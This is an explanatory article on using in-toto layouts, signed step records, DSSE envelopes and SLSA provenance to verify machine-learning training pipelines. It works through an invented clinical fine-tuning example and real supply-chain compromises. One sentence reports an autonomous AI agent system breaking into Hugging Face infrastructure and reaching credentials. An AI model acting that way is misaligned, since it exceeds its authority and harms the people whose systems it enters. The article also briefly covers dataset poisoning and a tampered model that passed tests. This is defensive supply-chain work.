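# In-toto attestations and signed pipeline records for machine-learning supply chains

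## Why a training pipeline needs records that can be checked

A signed pipeline record is a short, cryptographically signed file that states what went into one step of a production process, what came out and who carried out the step. Software developers use these records to show how they built a program, often in the format of in-toto, an open framework for software supply chains. Researchers have begun to apply them to machine-learning models, where the need for them is greater in one respect. Someone can usually read a program's source code and rebuild the program from it, but a trained model is a set of files holding billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which data, code and settings produced them. Information about who made a model, how and from what is usually called its provenance, and it has to come from outside these files.

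### From raw data to a released model

*Sentry* (2025) defines the machine-learning supply chain as the stages from collecting and preparing a dataset, through training and evaluation, to deployment. Every stage takes in and produces files, which are called artifacts. An artifact can be a dataset, a piece of code, a model or an evaluation report.

Engineers prepare raw text for training by removing duplicates and unusable documents, converting the rest to a uniform format and cutting the result into manageable pieces called shards. The training program reads the data in small batches and adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch to reduce errors. At intervals it saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The program is usually packaged in a container image, a bundle of system files and libraries that runs the same way on any machine, and it often runs on someone else's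 machines. Most producers download an open model from a public hub such as Hugging Face and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, so one producer's model is often built from another's.

In an invented example, a firm fine-tunes an open model to summarise clinical notes for a hospital. The work has five steps, and four parties each hold a signing key.

| Step | Who holds the key | What goes in | What comes out |
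|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Data team | Open model from a hub, raw clinical text | Local copies of both |
| Prepare | Data team | Raw clinical text | Dataset: 40 GB in 400 shards |
| Train | Rented GPU platform | Dataset, open model, training code, settings | Fine-tuned model: 14 GB in 4 files |
| Evaluate | Evaluator | Fine-tuned model, test cases | Evaluation report |
| Package | Release manager | Fine-tuned model, evaluation report | The release that the hospital downloads |

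The firm is the producer, and the company that runs the GPU platform is the platform operator. The hospital is the verifier because, before any clinician uses the model, it has to decide whether to believe what the firm tells it.

An outsider has no account on any of these systems and so tends to work through something the pipeline fetches, such as a software library or the open model itself. An insider with an account, such as someone on the data team, could slip a few hundred falsified notes into a shard after colleagues had reviewed the dataset. The firm itself could train on patient records it had no permission to use, or retrain the model after the evaluator had finished and ship the untested version with the old report. The platform operator could change the training code, or bill for three passes over the data and run only one. The firm's teams and the platform operator hold keys,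 so they could put a valid signature on a false record, while an outsider would have to steal a key first.

Testing a finished model does not reliably expose tampering. The Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* describes a 2023 case in which researchers altered a popular open model to spread misinformation and uploaded it to a public hub. The altered model passed ordinary tests and produced misinformation only on particular prompts.

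The hub that hosts a model is also part of the supply chain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. There probably was none, but a user who had kept no independent record of a model's files from before the break-in could not check.

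### Two attacks through the software underneath

The best-documented incidents involve the software around models. The first-hand accounts are good enough to show quite precisely what a record would have needed to contain.

Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who used pip to install the nightly build of PyTorch, a widely used training library, on Linux also received a malicious program. The nightly build depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own package index. An attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the public index for Python software, and pip gave PyPI precedence. That package contained a binary that collected environment variables, the contents of the folder for SSH login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them out disguised as domain-name queries. The binary ran only when a program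 imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default, and the stable releases of PyTorch were unaffected. The attacker did not need to break into PyTorch's own systems, because pip chose the package by name, and a name does not guarantee what a file contains.

The second case is LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models from many providers. An evaluation step that uses one model to grade another might well install it. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, traced the theft of the publishing passwords to the company's build service, the automated system that tests and publishes releases. All steps there shared one environment, which held the passwords as fixed values, and the service installed the security scanner Trivy without pinning its version. A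 compromised copy of Trivy ran, and the attacker obtained the passwords. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), early evidence suggested that the attacker then bypassed the official release process and uploaded the packages directly.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, because PyPI carried out the quarantine. From the download rate, PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took whatever version was latest. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because that image fixes the versions of its dependencies in advance.

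PyPI advises maintainers to use digital attestations, which are signed evidence of which release workflow published a package. With these, users can notice a release that came from anywhere else, but a missing attestation is informative only if genuine releases normally have one. In a third incident a month later, attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of PyTorch Lightning, a framework for writing training code. The developers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), confirms the compromise. Costa (2026), in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, an analysis for the security vendor Safety, concluded that the attacker had bypassed the normal build. She had to infer this from the lack of a matching release on GitHub and from an upload made with Python 3.14.3, where the genuine release had used 3.9.25. The malicious version had no attestation, but neither did the clean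 one before it, so a missing attestation gave users no warning.

After the March upload, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and began signing its Docker images. Dholakia and Jaff wanted users to be able to verify independently that a release came from the company. On 21 October 2026, by LiteLLM's account, its release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reported that the hackers had used compromised GitHub access tokens to push and approve the malicious packages. Checking for the company's signature would have caught an upload like the one in March, had the company been signing its packages then, but it would not have caught the October release, because the real pipeline signed it.

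### Digests and signatures

These records rely on two tools from cryptography. The first, a cryptographic hash function, takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the digest. The function SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The digest of the five-byte text "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the first letter changes only one byte, but the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and nothing in the two digests shows that the texts were nearly identical. Changing one bit in one weight of a 14 GB model likewise produces a digest with no visible resemblance to the original.

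A SHA-256 digest can stand for one exact sequence of bytes. Many files must share each digest, since there are more possible files than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. An attacker would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a different file that matches a given digest. A dishonest producer who can prepare both the harmless file and the harmful one would need around 2¹²⁸ attempts, still far more than any computer could make. PyTorch's incident report included the digest of the malicious binary so that anyone could test a suspect file against it.

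A digest on its own does not show where it came from. An attacker who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the digest printed beside it. A digital signature deals with this. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Signing combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that message:

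- Sign(private key, message) → signature
- Verify(public key, message, signature) → accept or reject

Suppose the release manager in the invented firm signs a message containing the release's name and the digests of its four model files. If someone alters a file on the way to the hospital, its digest no longer matches the one in the message. If the attacker corrects the digest in the message, the signature is no longer valid, and making a new one requires the private key. Only the public key therefore has to come from a source that the attacker cannot edit. LiteLLM recommends fetching its public key from a fixed commit in its code repository. A commit is a saved state of the code with its own digest. LiteLLM also offers a release tag as a more convenient option, but someone with enough access could move the tag.

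The hospital can verify from the signature that somebody with the release manager's private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true or that the release manager used the key.

Digests computed later can also help, though less with models than with ordinary software. After the March attack, LiteLLM checked 20 earlier releases on PyPI by computing each one's SHA-256 digest, scanning it for known traces of the malware and comparing its contents with the corresponding commit. This was possible because a Python package consists largely of the same readable files as its repository. The equivalent check for a model would be to retrain it, which costs about as much as the first run and often does not reproduce the same bytes. A later audit of the weights cannot recover the digests of the 400 shards if nobody recorded them when training began.

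### What producers already publish

Producers document their models with model cards and experiment trackers. A model card is a page of text, usually beside the download, that describes the training data, intended uses and test results. An experiment tracker is a program that logs the settings and scores of each training run, mostly for the engineers' own use. Both are useful, but they contain claims that a reader has to take on trust. The producer writes the model card and can edit it at any time, and a phrase such as "fine-tuned on 400 shards of de-identified notes" does not identify the shards. The tracker stores whatever the training script sends to it, and an administrator can often change the entries afterwards. Neither normally carries a signature over the digests of the files it describes, so a card written for one version of a model can accompany another version without anyone noticing.

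The content need not change much to become checkable. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a producer can record of a training run:

- the versions or digests of the datasets, and how the run sampled from them;
- the training scripts, configuration and commits;
- the software libraries and the container image;
- the learning-rate schedule, batch size, random seeds and similar settings;
- the type of accelerator chip and the versions of its drivers;
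- start and end times, a checksum of the logs and the digests of the outputs.

A good tracker already records most of this. The proposal adds a signature and ties the claims to the model's digest, so nobody can move them from one set of weights to another. A signed claim can still be false, but the signer can't quietly change it or easily deny having made it.

Inventories differ from process records, though people often confuse the two. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of a model's datasets, base models, software and settings. CycloneDX and SPDX, two established formats for software inventories, now have extensions for AIBOMs. When the hospital learns of something like the torchtriton attack, it can search its AIBOMs for every model whose training environment contained the package. An AIBOM is much less useful for establishing what happened during training. According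 to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), it can name a model that someone used, but it is still a description of composition.

In the invented case, the AIBOM might correctly list the clinical dataset, the open model and the version of PyTorch, but the hospital still could not tell whether the GPU platform trained on the shards that the data team had prepared. With two process records, the hospital could check whether the parties' accounts agree. The data team signs the digests of the 400 shards it prepared, and the platform signs the digests of the shards it used for training. The hospital then compares the two lists and would find a mismatched digest for any substituted shard.

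A record that describes a process is not enough by itself. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) mentions W3C PROV and OpenLineage, which describe how data passed through a pipeline, alongside in-toto and related systems, in which a party signs statements about who made an artifact and from which inputs. The prototype in *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), an inventory of a system's components, that refers to a signed in-toto record of the training run, and a verifier checks both. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns that neither an inventory nor a signed production record should automatically count as proof that a system is safe or that a human with authority approved it.

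### Three questions for the hospital

When the release arrives, the hospital can put three questions to the records that come with it. They get harder in this order.

1. **Are these the same bytes?** The hospital computes the digests of the four model files and compares them with the signed ones. It can do the same for anything else it holds a copy of. This check would have stopped the false torchtriton package for anyone who had fixed the digest of the genuine one beforehand.

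2. **Did the permitted party perform each step?** For this the hospital needs a signed record of every step and a list, agreed in advance, of whose key may sign which. In-toto supplies a format for both. A stolen publishing password does not satisfy the check, while an attacker who controls the permitted signer, as in LiteLLM's October release, passes it.

3. **Did the stated computation really run?** The GPU platform may sign a record that it trained the open model on these 400 shards, with this code, for three passes. The digests can match and the key can be the right one although the platform ran one pass, or ran different code. The hospital can trust the platform operator on this point. Otherwise it needs evidence that the operator cannot simply write, for instance a report signed by the processor itself, which a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the chip, can provide.

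## How in-toto describes a pipeline and checks its steps

The Secure Systems Lab at New York University created in-toto in 2015, according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the project (CNCF, 2022). Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) set out the design in *in-toto* and compared it with past attacks. They argued that securing individual steps was not enough, because an attacker could still swap files between steps or leave a step out. For instance, when someone broke into Linux Mint's web server, users downloaded a modified disk image even though every package in it carried a signature.

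In-toto had few users at the time. CNCF's *in-toto Joint Security Assessment* (2019) lists one public case study from a company, the monitoring service Datadog. The project released version 1.0 of its specification in June 2023. It reached graduation, CNCF's highest maturity level, on 10 February 2025, according to CNCF's *in-toto* entry. CNCF's graduation announcement (2025) names two software companies, SolarWinds and Autodesk, as users and does not mention model training. in-toto's *Specifications* lists version 1.0 as the stable version. The project is developing a newer format for signed statements separately and plans to include it in a later version.

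### The layout

In-toto defines three roles. The project owner writes and signs a file called the layout, which sets out the pipeline's steps and who may perform each one. Functionaries, who can be people or automated services, perform the steps and sign a record of each. The client, or verifier, compares the records with the layout before using the result.

In the invented example, the firm's security lead could act as project owner, using a fifth key in addition to the four that the steps in the table require. The data team, the GPU platform, the evaluator and the release manager are the functionaries, and the hospital is the client. The pipeline's layout might look like the shortened version below, which uses plain names instead of the long key identifiers in a real layout and omits three of the five steps and the security lead's signature.

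```
{
  "_type": "layout",
  "expires": "2027-03-31T00:00:00Z",
  "keys": { "data-team": "...", "gpu-platform": "...",
            "evaluator": "...", "release-manager": "..." },
  "steps": [
    { "name": "prepare",
      "pubkeys": ["data-team"],
      "threshold": 1,
      "expected_materials": [
        ["MATCH", "raw/*", "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "fetch"],
        ["DISALLOW", "*"] ],
      "expected_products": [
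        ["CREATE", "data/*"],
        ["DISALLOW", "*"] ] },

    { "name": "train",
      "pubkeys": ["gpu-platform"],
      "threshold": 1,
      "expected_command": ["python", "train.py", "run.json"],
      "expected_materials": [
        ["MATCH", "data/*", "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "prepare"],
        ["MATCH", "base/*", "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "fetch"],
        ["ALLOW", "train.py"],
        ["ALLOW", "run.json"],
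        ["DISALLOW", "*"] ],
      "expected_products": [
        ["CREATE", "model/*"],
        ["DISALLOW", "*"] ] }
  ],
  "inspections": [
    { "name": "unpack",
      "run": ["tar", "-xf", "release.tar"],
      "expected_materials": [
        ["MATCH", "release.tar", "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "package"],
        ["DISALLOW", "release.tar"] ],
      "expected_products": [
        ["MATCH", "model/*", "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "train"],
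        ["DISALLOW", "model/*"] ] }
  ]
}
```

Each step has a name, a list of authorized signing keys, and a threshold, which is the minimum number of functionaries who must sign matching records. In-toto calls a step's input files materials and its output files products. Each step has one list of rules for its materials and another for its products, which govern which files may appear and where they must come from. An inspection is a command that the verifier runs on its own machine. Here the hospital uses one to unpack the release and compare the model files inside with those that training produced.

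The verification procedure that Torres-Arias and colleagues published does not compare the expected command with the command in the step record, so the expected command offers less protection than it may seem to.

In-toto checks whether the work followed the layout, not whether the layout is any good. The specification, in-toto (2023), gives the example of a project owner whose layout leaves out code review and has the software built on an untrusted server. Work that followed this layout would pass verification. The hospital therefore has to read the layout, or agree on it with the firm beforehand, as well as check its signature.

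### The step records

A step record in in-toto's original format is called a link. It contains the name of the step, the command, the path and digest of every material and product, and byproducts such as the program's printed output and return value. The functionary usually makes the record with in-toto-run, a tool that hashes the materials, runs the command, hashes the products and signs the result. For steps that involve more than one command, such as editing files by hand, in-toto's *Layout Creation Example* points to a second tool, in-toto-record.

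Suppose someone with access to the firm's storage replaces shard 217 of the 400 after the data team has signed its record and before the GPU platform reads the data. The data team's record lists the shard's original digest. Only the first six characters of each digest appear here, and dots stand for omitted entries.

```
{
  "_type": "link",
  "name": "prepare",
  "command": ["python", "prepare.py"],
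  "materials": { "raw/notes.txt": {"sha256": "5be210..."} },
  "products": {
    "data/shard-000": {"sha256": "3f9c21..."},
    ...
    "data/shard-217": {"sha256": "a41e07..."},
    ...
  },
  "byproducts": {"return-value": 0},
  "environment": {}
}
```

The platform hashes what it receives, so its record lists the digest of the replacement.

```
{
  "_type": "link",
  "name": "train",
  "command": ["python", "train.py", "run.json"],
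  "materials": {
    "data/shard-000": {"sha256": "3f9c21..."},
    ...
    "data/shard-217": {"sha256": "d90b5c..."},
    ...
    "base/weights-1": {"sha256": "08e4f6..."},
    "train.py":       {"sha256": "c7732a..."},
    "run.json":       {"sha256": "e15d90..."}
  },
  "products": {
    "model/part-1": {"sha256": "91b3dd..."},
    ...
  },
  "byproducts": {"return-value": 0},
  "environment": {}
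}
```

Both records are honest, and each functionary's signature is valid.

A record covers only the files that the functionary told the tool to hash. For example, the libraries that train.py loads from the container image do not appear above, so the rules cannot apply to them. In-toto also compares only file contents and ignores permissions and timestamps.

### The artifact rules

The layout's author can choose from seven rules. Most take a pattern in which an asterisk stands for any text, so `data/*` covers all 400 shards.

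| Rule | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE | The product was not among the step's materials | `CREATE model/*`: the fine-tuned weights are new |
| DELETE | The material is not among the step's products | `DELETE raw/names.csv`: the data team does not pass on the list of patients |
| MODIFY | The product was among the materials, with a different digest | `MODIFY raw/notes.txt`: a step that removes names from the file has changed it |
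| ALLOW | The file may be present, with any digest | `ALLOW run.json`: the settings may vary |
| DISALLOW | No file that fits the pattern remains | `DISALLOW *`: nothing else may be present |
| REQUIRE | The file is present | `REQUIRE data/shard-000` |
| MATCH | The file has the same path and digest as in the named step | `MATCH data/* WITH PRODUCTS FROM prepare` |

The order of the rules matters, and *in-toto security self-assessment* (Torres-Arias and Cappos, 2019) compares them to firewall rules. In-toto starts with a list of all the step's materials, or all its products, and goes through the rules from top to bottom. Each rule removes the files it accepts from the list, so later rules no longer apply to them. A DISALLOW rule makes verification fail if any file matching its pattern is still on the list. As the last rule, `DISALLOW *` therefore rejects only the files that no earlier rule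 has accepted, whereas as the first rule it would reject every file, including legitimate ones.

By default, in-toto allows any file that no rule forbids, so leaving out a final `DISALLOW *` rule is dangerous. The project's README, as reproduced on ecosyste.ms, recommends that rule for most steps. It is especially important after a MATCH rule. In the algorithm that Torres-Arias and colleagues published, a MATCH rule fails as soon as two digests differ. The project's Python tool instead leaves the differing file on the list of files still to be checked. Verification then fails only if a later DISALLOW rule applies to that file, so a MATCH rule has no effect in this tool unless a DISALLOW rule follows it.

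A `MATCH` rule connects one step to another. For the shards, the tool selects every file under `data/` in the platform's materials, finds the file with the same path in the data team's products, and compares their digests. If the platform had stored the dataset in a folder called `job`, the author could write `MATCH data/* IN job WITH PRODUCTS FROM prepare`, and the tool would remove `job/` from each path before comparing.

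The tool checks that every shard in the platform's materials came from the data team, but it doesn't check that the platform received all of the data team's shards. If the platform trained on 200 of the 400 shards and listed only those, it would pass. The author could catch this by adding a REQUIRE rule for each shard above the MATCH rule, because MATCH removes the files from the list.

The example layout also does not check the contents of `train.py`. None of the five steps produces the training code, so a MATCH rule has nothing to compare it with, and no rule can specify a fixed digest. The layout can only allow a file of that name with any contents, so the platform operator could change the code and still pass verification. To prevent this, the security lead would have to add a step in which the firm's engineers sign the code, then replace the ALLOW rule with a MATCH rule that refers to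 that step.

### Verification, with and without the rule

The hospital runs in-toto's verification tool on the release, the layout and the step records. It also gives the tool the security lead's public key, which the hospital obtained separately. The tool then works through five stages.

1. It checks the signature on the layout with the security lead's public key and makes sure that the layout has not expired.
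2. It gathers the records for each step.
3. It discards any record whose signature does not fit one of the keys that the layout lists for that step. If fewer records remain than the threshold requires, verification fails.
4. It applies the artifact rules to the materials and products of every step.
5. It runs the inspections and applies the rules again, this time including the files that the inspections read or produced.

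Inspections come last so that the hospital does not run a command on a file that no functionary made. If any stage fails, the tool blocks the installation and gives the reason.

With the altered shard, the first three stages succeed because the layout is genuine and current and the correct party signed each record. In the fourth stage, the tool applies the train step's rule `MATCH data/* WITH PRODUCTS FROM prepare`. The digests match for 399 shards. For shard 217, the data team's record has a41e07 and the platform's has d90b5c, so verification fails. The hospital learns which file differs but not who changed it. The records would look the same if the data team or the platform had signed a false digest.

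Suppose the security lead had written `ALLOW data/*` in place of the MATCH rule, perhaps to silence errors while testing. The tool accepts all 400 shards because their paths match the pattern, and verification succeeds. Both digests are still in the signed records, and an auditor who compared the two lists by hand would notice the difference, but the hospital sees only that the release passed. Placing `ALLOW data/*` one line above the MATCH rule has the same effect, because no shards are left to compare when the tool reaches MATCH. This mistake is harder to spot, because someone skimming the layout would see the right rule.

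### Thresholds and sublayouts

A threshold above one makes a step depend on several functionaries. If the evaluation step has a threshold of two, for instance, two evaluators must each run the tests and sign a record. The records must agree exactly, and in-toto's Go implementation merges them only if they all list the same materials and products, so even a different date in each evaluation report could cause a failure.

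Debian, the Linux distribution, uses thresholds to check its software packages. Several independent organisations rebuild each package from source and sign the result, and a user can require that a certain number of them produced the same file. This works because Debian has worked to make its builds reproducible to the last bit. Training a model twice often gives different weights, so two honest platforms would usually fail a threshold of two. Thresholds are therefore least practical for training, which is also the step the hospital can least easily check for itself.

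When the project owner does not know how a functionary will carry out a step, the functionary can supply a sublayout, which is a layout for that step alone, with its own smaller steps and keys. The specification suggests this for software that comes from outside. For example, a Linux distribution could rely on a sublayout from a program's original developers for everything that happened in their repository. The publisher of the open model could likewise supply a sublayout for its training run. This would show how the model's files were made, whereas the firm's fetch record shows only which files the data team downloaded. However, whoever signs a sublayout also decides whose keys count within it, so the hospital would have to trust people whom the security lead never chose.

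### When someone steals a key

The specification assumes that functionaries and project owners are not malicious, though it aims to make their actions traceable if they are. Torres-Arias and colleagues treat a dishonest functionary as equivalent to a stolen key, which is the more useful assumption for the hospital. In either case, someone can sign whatever they like for one step, and the damage depends on that step and the rules around it.

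An attacker with the evaluator's key could sign a favourable report for a model that had failed its tests, but could not replace the model, because the hospital's inspection compares the weights in the release with the products of training. The same inspection limits what an attacker could do with the release manager's key.

The data team's key would be more useful to an attacker, who could put falsified notes into the dataset and sign a new prepare record with the matching digests. The MATCH rule would then pass, because it would compare the falsified shards with themselves. The data team in the example uses one key for both the fetch and prepare steps, so the attacker could also substitute a different open model. Separate keys would limit the damage to one step. An attacker with the platform's key could present any weights as the result of the training run. Torres-Arias and colleagues also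 describe an attacker keeping files that a step should have removed, such as the list of patients' names.

An attacker who steals a functionary key must still deliver the false record and the altered files to the hospital. If the threshold is two, the attacker must also steal a second key.

The project owner's key has no such limits. Whoever holds it can write a new layout that lists their own keys for every step, sign all the records, and produce a release that passes every check. Torres-Arias and colleagues recommend requiring several keys to sign the layout and keeping the owner's key offline, which is practical because the owner rarely needs it. Neither measure protects the hospital from a dishonest producer. If the firm wants to skip the evaluation, its security lead can sign a layout without that step. The hospital would notice only if it knew what the layout should contain.

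If a functionary's key is stolen, the project owner publishes a new layout that omits it. Every record signed with that key then becomes invalid, so the functionary has to sign the legitimate ones again with a new key. An attacker can still present the old layout to a hospital that has not seen the new one, and it will pass verification until it expires. The specification leaves this problem to other systems and recommends The Update Framework (TUF), which distributes keys and signed files in a way that prevents such replays. A short expiry date also helps, but the project owner then has to use their own signing key more often.

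### The 2019 evaluation

Torres-Arias and colleagues collected 30 software supply chain incidents from January 2010 to January 2019. For each, they judged whether the attacker had used a compromised key and which part of the supply chain the attacker had reached. They then estimated how the same attack would have fared against three organisations that already used in-toto. Datadog used it for the plug-ins of its monitoring software, Debian for its independent rebuilds, and Control Plane for its security tool kubesec.

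The in-toto paper examined 30 incidents and found no key compromise in 23 of them. It concluded that all three deployments would have stopped those 23, but that they would have differed in how well they protected against the other seven.

| Incidents | Datadog | Debian rebuilds | Control Plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 without a compromised key | Stops all | Stops all | Stops all |
| Keydnap, a backdoored PyPI package | Stops both | Stops both | Stops both |
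| CCleaner, Red Hat | Stops both | Stops both | Stops neither |
| NotPetya, Operation Red, KingSlayer | Stops all | Stops none | Stops none |
| Share of the 30 | 100% | 90% | 83% |

The attackers behind Keydnap signed their program with a stolen Apple developer certificate, which would not have been a functionary's key in any of the three layouts. In the PyPI case, the attacker used a developer's login key to upload a package whose contents did not match the source code. The other five attacks required stronger protection. Much of that protection came from thresholds, which the Control Plane layout did not use. Nobody knew whether the NotPetya attackers had a key, so Torres-Arias and colleagues assumed that they did.

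In-toto's designers estimated these percentages without replaying the attacks. I expect the real figures to be lower, mainly because the 23 incidents without a compromised key happened to organisations that did not use in-toto. If they had used it, many would have kept functionary keys on the same servers that the attackers broke into. Even Datadog kept the keys for its automated build steps online, although its developers signed the source code with a hardware device.

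Some of the judgements also seem generous. The 23 include XcodeGhost, in which developers unknowingly compiled their apps with a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools. An honest functionary would have signed the infected program, and it is hard to see how Control Plane's single build would have exposed it. Another seven were attacks on code repositories, which in-toto would have stopped only if the developer who signed the source code had not also signed the attacker's changes.

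All 30 incidents concerned software, and none involved training a model. The methods that did best are also hard to apply to model training. Datadog's plug-ins are readable Python files, so its inspection can unpack a plug-in and compare the contents with the source code that a developer signed. The hospital cannot compare a file of weights with the clinical notes in that way. Debian's approach depends on a build producing the same result twice. A typical training pipeline, with one platform and a threshold of one, most resembles Control Plane's, which had the lowest score.

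The evaluation also measured time and storage overhead for Datadog's plug-ins. Verification added less than 0.6 seconds to each installation on an ordinary laptop with the files already downloaded, most of it spent checking signatures. Layouts and step records took up about 19 per cent of the storage in Datadog's repository. Torres-Arias and colleagues estimated that tracking fewer files and using shorter signatures could reduce this to 13 per cent. For most plug-ins, the records were less than 44 per cent of the plug-in's size. In the worst case they were slightly larger than the plug-in, because the source step had recorded 316 files and only 12 of them went into the package.

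These proportions would be quite different for a model, because the size of a record depends on the number of files, not their size. For 400 shards totaling 40 gigabytes, a list of the shards and their digests takes up roughly 40 kilobytes. Hashing the data would take far longer than checking the signatures, but Datadog's plug-ins are too small to show how long.

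## Signed statements, signing identities and public logs

A link records that someone ran a step, and which files went in and came out. The hospital may also want other kinds of signed claims, for instance that a second person reviewed the training code or that the model passed a safety test. In-toto's newer format supports these by separating the claim from the signed wrapper around it. Any party can sign a claim of any type about any artifact, without knowing who else has signed what. The in-toto project calls such a signed statement an attestation.

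### Predicate, statement, envelope and bundle

Xygeni's *Attestation format*, the documentation of a security vendor's signing tool, describes four layers. From the inside outwards they are:

- the predicate, which holds the claim itself in a schema made for that kind of claim;
- the statement, which ties the predicate to artifacts by their digests and names the schema;
- the envelope, which carries the statement's exact bytes and one or more signatures;
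- the bundle, a file that groups several envelopes.

SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends JSON Lines, a text format, for the bundle, with one envelope on each line. It does not specify where signers should store their statements or how verifiers should find them. Nobody signs the bundle as a whole, so anyone who passes it on can remove a statement, such as a failed evaluation, without invalidating the remaining signatures.

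A statement has four fields.

| Field | Required | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `_type` | Yes | The format and its major version, at present `https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1` |
| `subject` | Yes | The artifacts that the claim is about, each with one or more digests and, optionally, a name |
| `predicateType` | Yes | An address that identifies the predicate's schema |
| `predicate` | No | The claim |

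Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, verifiers match artifacts purely by digest, so a statement about `model/part-1` applies equally to a copy of that file under another name. If an artifact has digests from several hash functions, one matching digest is enough, so the choice of functions matters. In-toto's Go library still recognises MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same digest. If the hospital accepted MD5, a dishonest producer could have a harmless file evaluated and then ship a harmful one with the same digest. Under the specification, the producer and verifier must agree on acceptable functions, and the hospital should insist on SHA-256 or something at least as strong.

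In-toto lists 1.0 as the stable version of the attestation framework, but the repository that holds the specification has reached release 1.2.0. GitLab's *Go*, an automated request to update a software dependency, reproduces that release's notes, which list clarifications to the envelope and several new predicates. The major version is still 1, and new work such as *Agentic process evidence* still uses the same `_type`.

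### The bytes that a signature covers

The envelope follows a small standard called DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. It has a payload, which is the statement, a payload type, and a list of signatures. The signer does not sign the payload alone. As Sigstore's *package dsse* specifies, the signature covers a longer string, the pre-authentication encoding, which also contains the type and both lengths:

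```
PAE(type, body) = "DSSEv1" + SP + LEN(type) + SP + type
                           + SP + LEN(body) + SP + body
```

SP is a space, and LEN is a length in bytes, written as an ordinary decimal number. For in-toto statements PyPI always uses the 28-character type `application/vnd.in-toto+json`. Release 1.2.0 of the framework also allows types that name the predicate, according to the notes that GitLab reproduces. With PyPI's type and the five-byte text "hello" as the body, the signer would sign this:

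```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 5 hello
```

The signature covers the type as well as the body because different programs can read the same bytes differently. If the release manager used one key for both in-toto statements and deployment orders in another format, and the signature covered only the body, an attacker could relabel a signed file of one kind and feed it to a program that expects the other. Signing the type prevents this because relabelling the file then makes its signature invalid.

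The lengths remove a second ambiguity. Without them, a type `a b` with a body `c` and a type `a` with a body `b c` would both produce `a b c`, so one signature would be valid for both. When the lengths are included, the first string contains `3 a b 1 c` and the second contains `1 a 3 b c`.

DSSE also lets a verifier check the signature before parsing the content, because the signature covers the bytes exactly as they arrived. To check an original in-toto link, a program first has to parse the file and rewrite it in a standard form, which exposes the parser to files that nobody trustworthy has signed.

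### The train step as a signed statement

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that grades build platforms by how well they protect their records. It also defines the most widely used predicate for describing how an artifact was made. According to VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, the current SLSA version is 1.2, but the predicate's type still ends in `v1` because only an incompatible change would alter the type.

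This is a full statement for the train step of the invented pipeline, from a run in which nobody tampered with the shards. Dots replace repeated entries and the ends of digests.

```
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "model/part-1", "digest": {"sha256": "91b3dd..."} },
    { "name": "model/part-2", "digest": {"sha256": "6ac408..."} },
    { "name": "model/part-3", "digest": {"sha256": "f2059e..."} },
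    { "name": "model/part-4", "digest": {"sha256": "3d77b1..."} }
  ],
  "predicateType": "https://slsa.dev/provenance/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "https://gpu-platform.example/fine-tune/v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "dataset":   "https://store.example/firm/data",
        "baseModel": "https://store.example/firm/base",
        "code":      "https://store.example/firm/train.py",
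        "config":    "https://store.example/firm/run.json",
        "image":     "https://registry.example/firm/trainer:7"
      },
      "internalParameters": {
        "accelerator": "8 x H100",
        "driver": "570.86"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "data/shard-000", "digest": {"sha256": "3f9c21..."} },
        ...
        { "name": "data/shard-217", "digest": {"sha256": "a41e07..."} },
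        ...
        { "name": "base/weights-1", "digest": {"sha256": "08e4f6..."} },
        ...
        { "name": "train.py",       "digest": {"sha256": "c7732a..."} },
        { "name": "run.json",       "digest": {"sha256": "e15d90..."} },
        { "name": "trainer:7",      "digest": {"sha256": "b80c36..."} }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "https://gpu-platform.example/managed-training" },
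      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "https://gpu-platform.example/runs/20931",
        "startedOn":  "2026-11-02T08:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-11-03T02:41:09Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
        { "name": "train.log", "digest": {"sha256": "0b94e2..."} }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The subject corresponds to a link's products, and `resolvedDependencies` corresponds to its materials. The `buildType` points to the platform's page on how to read the parameters.

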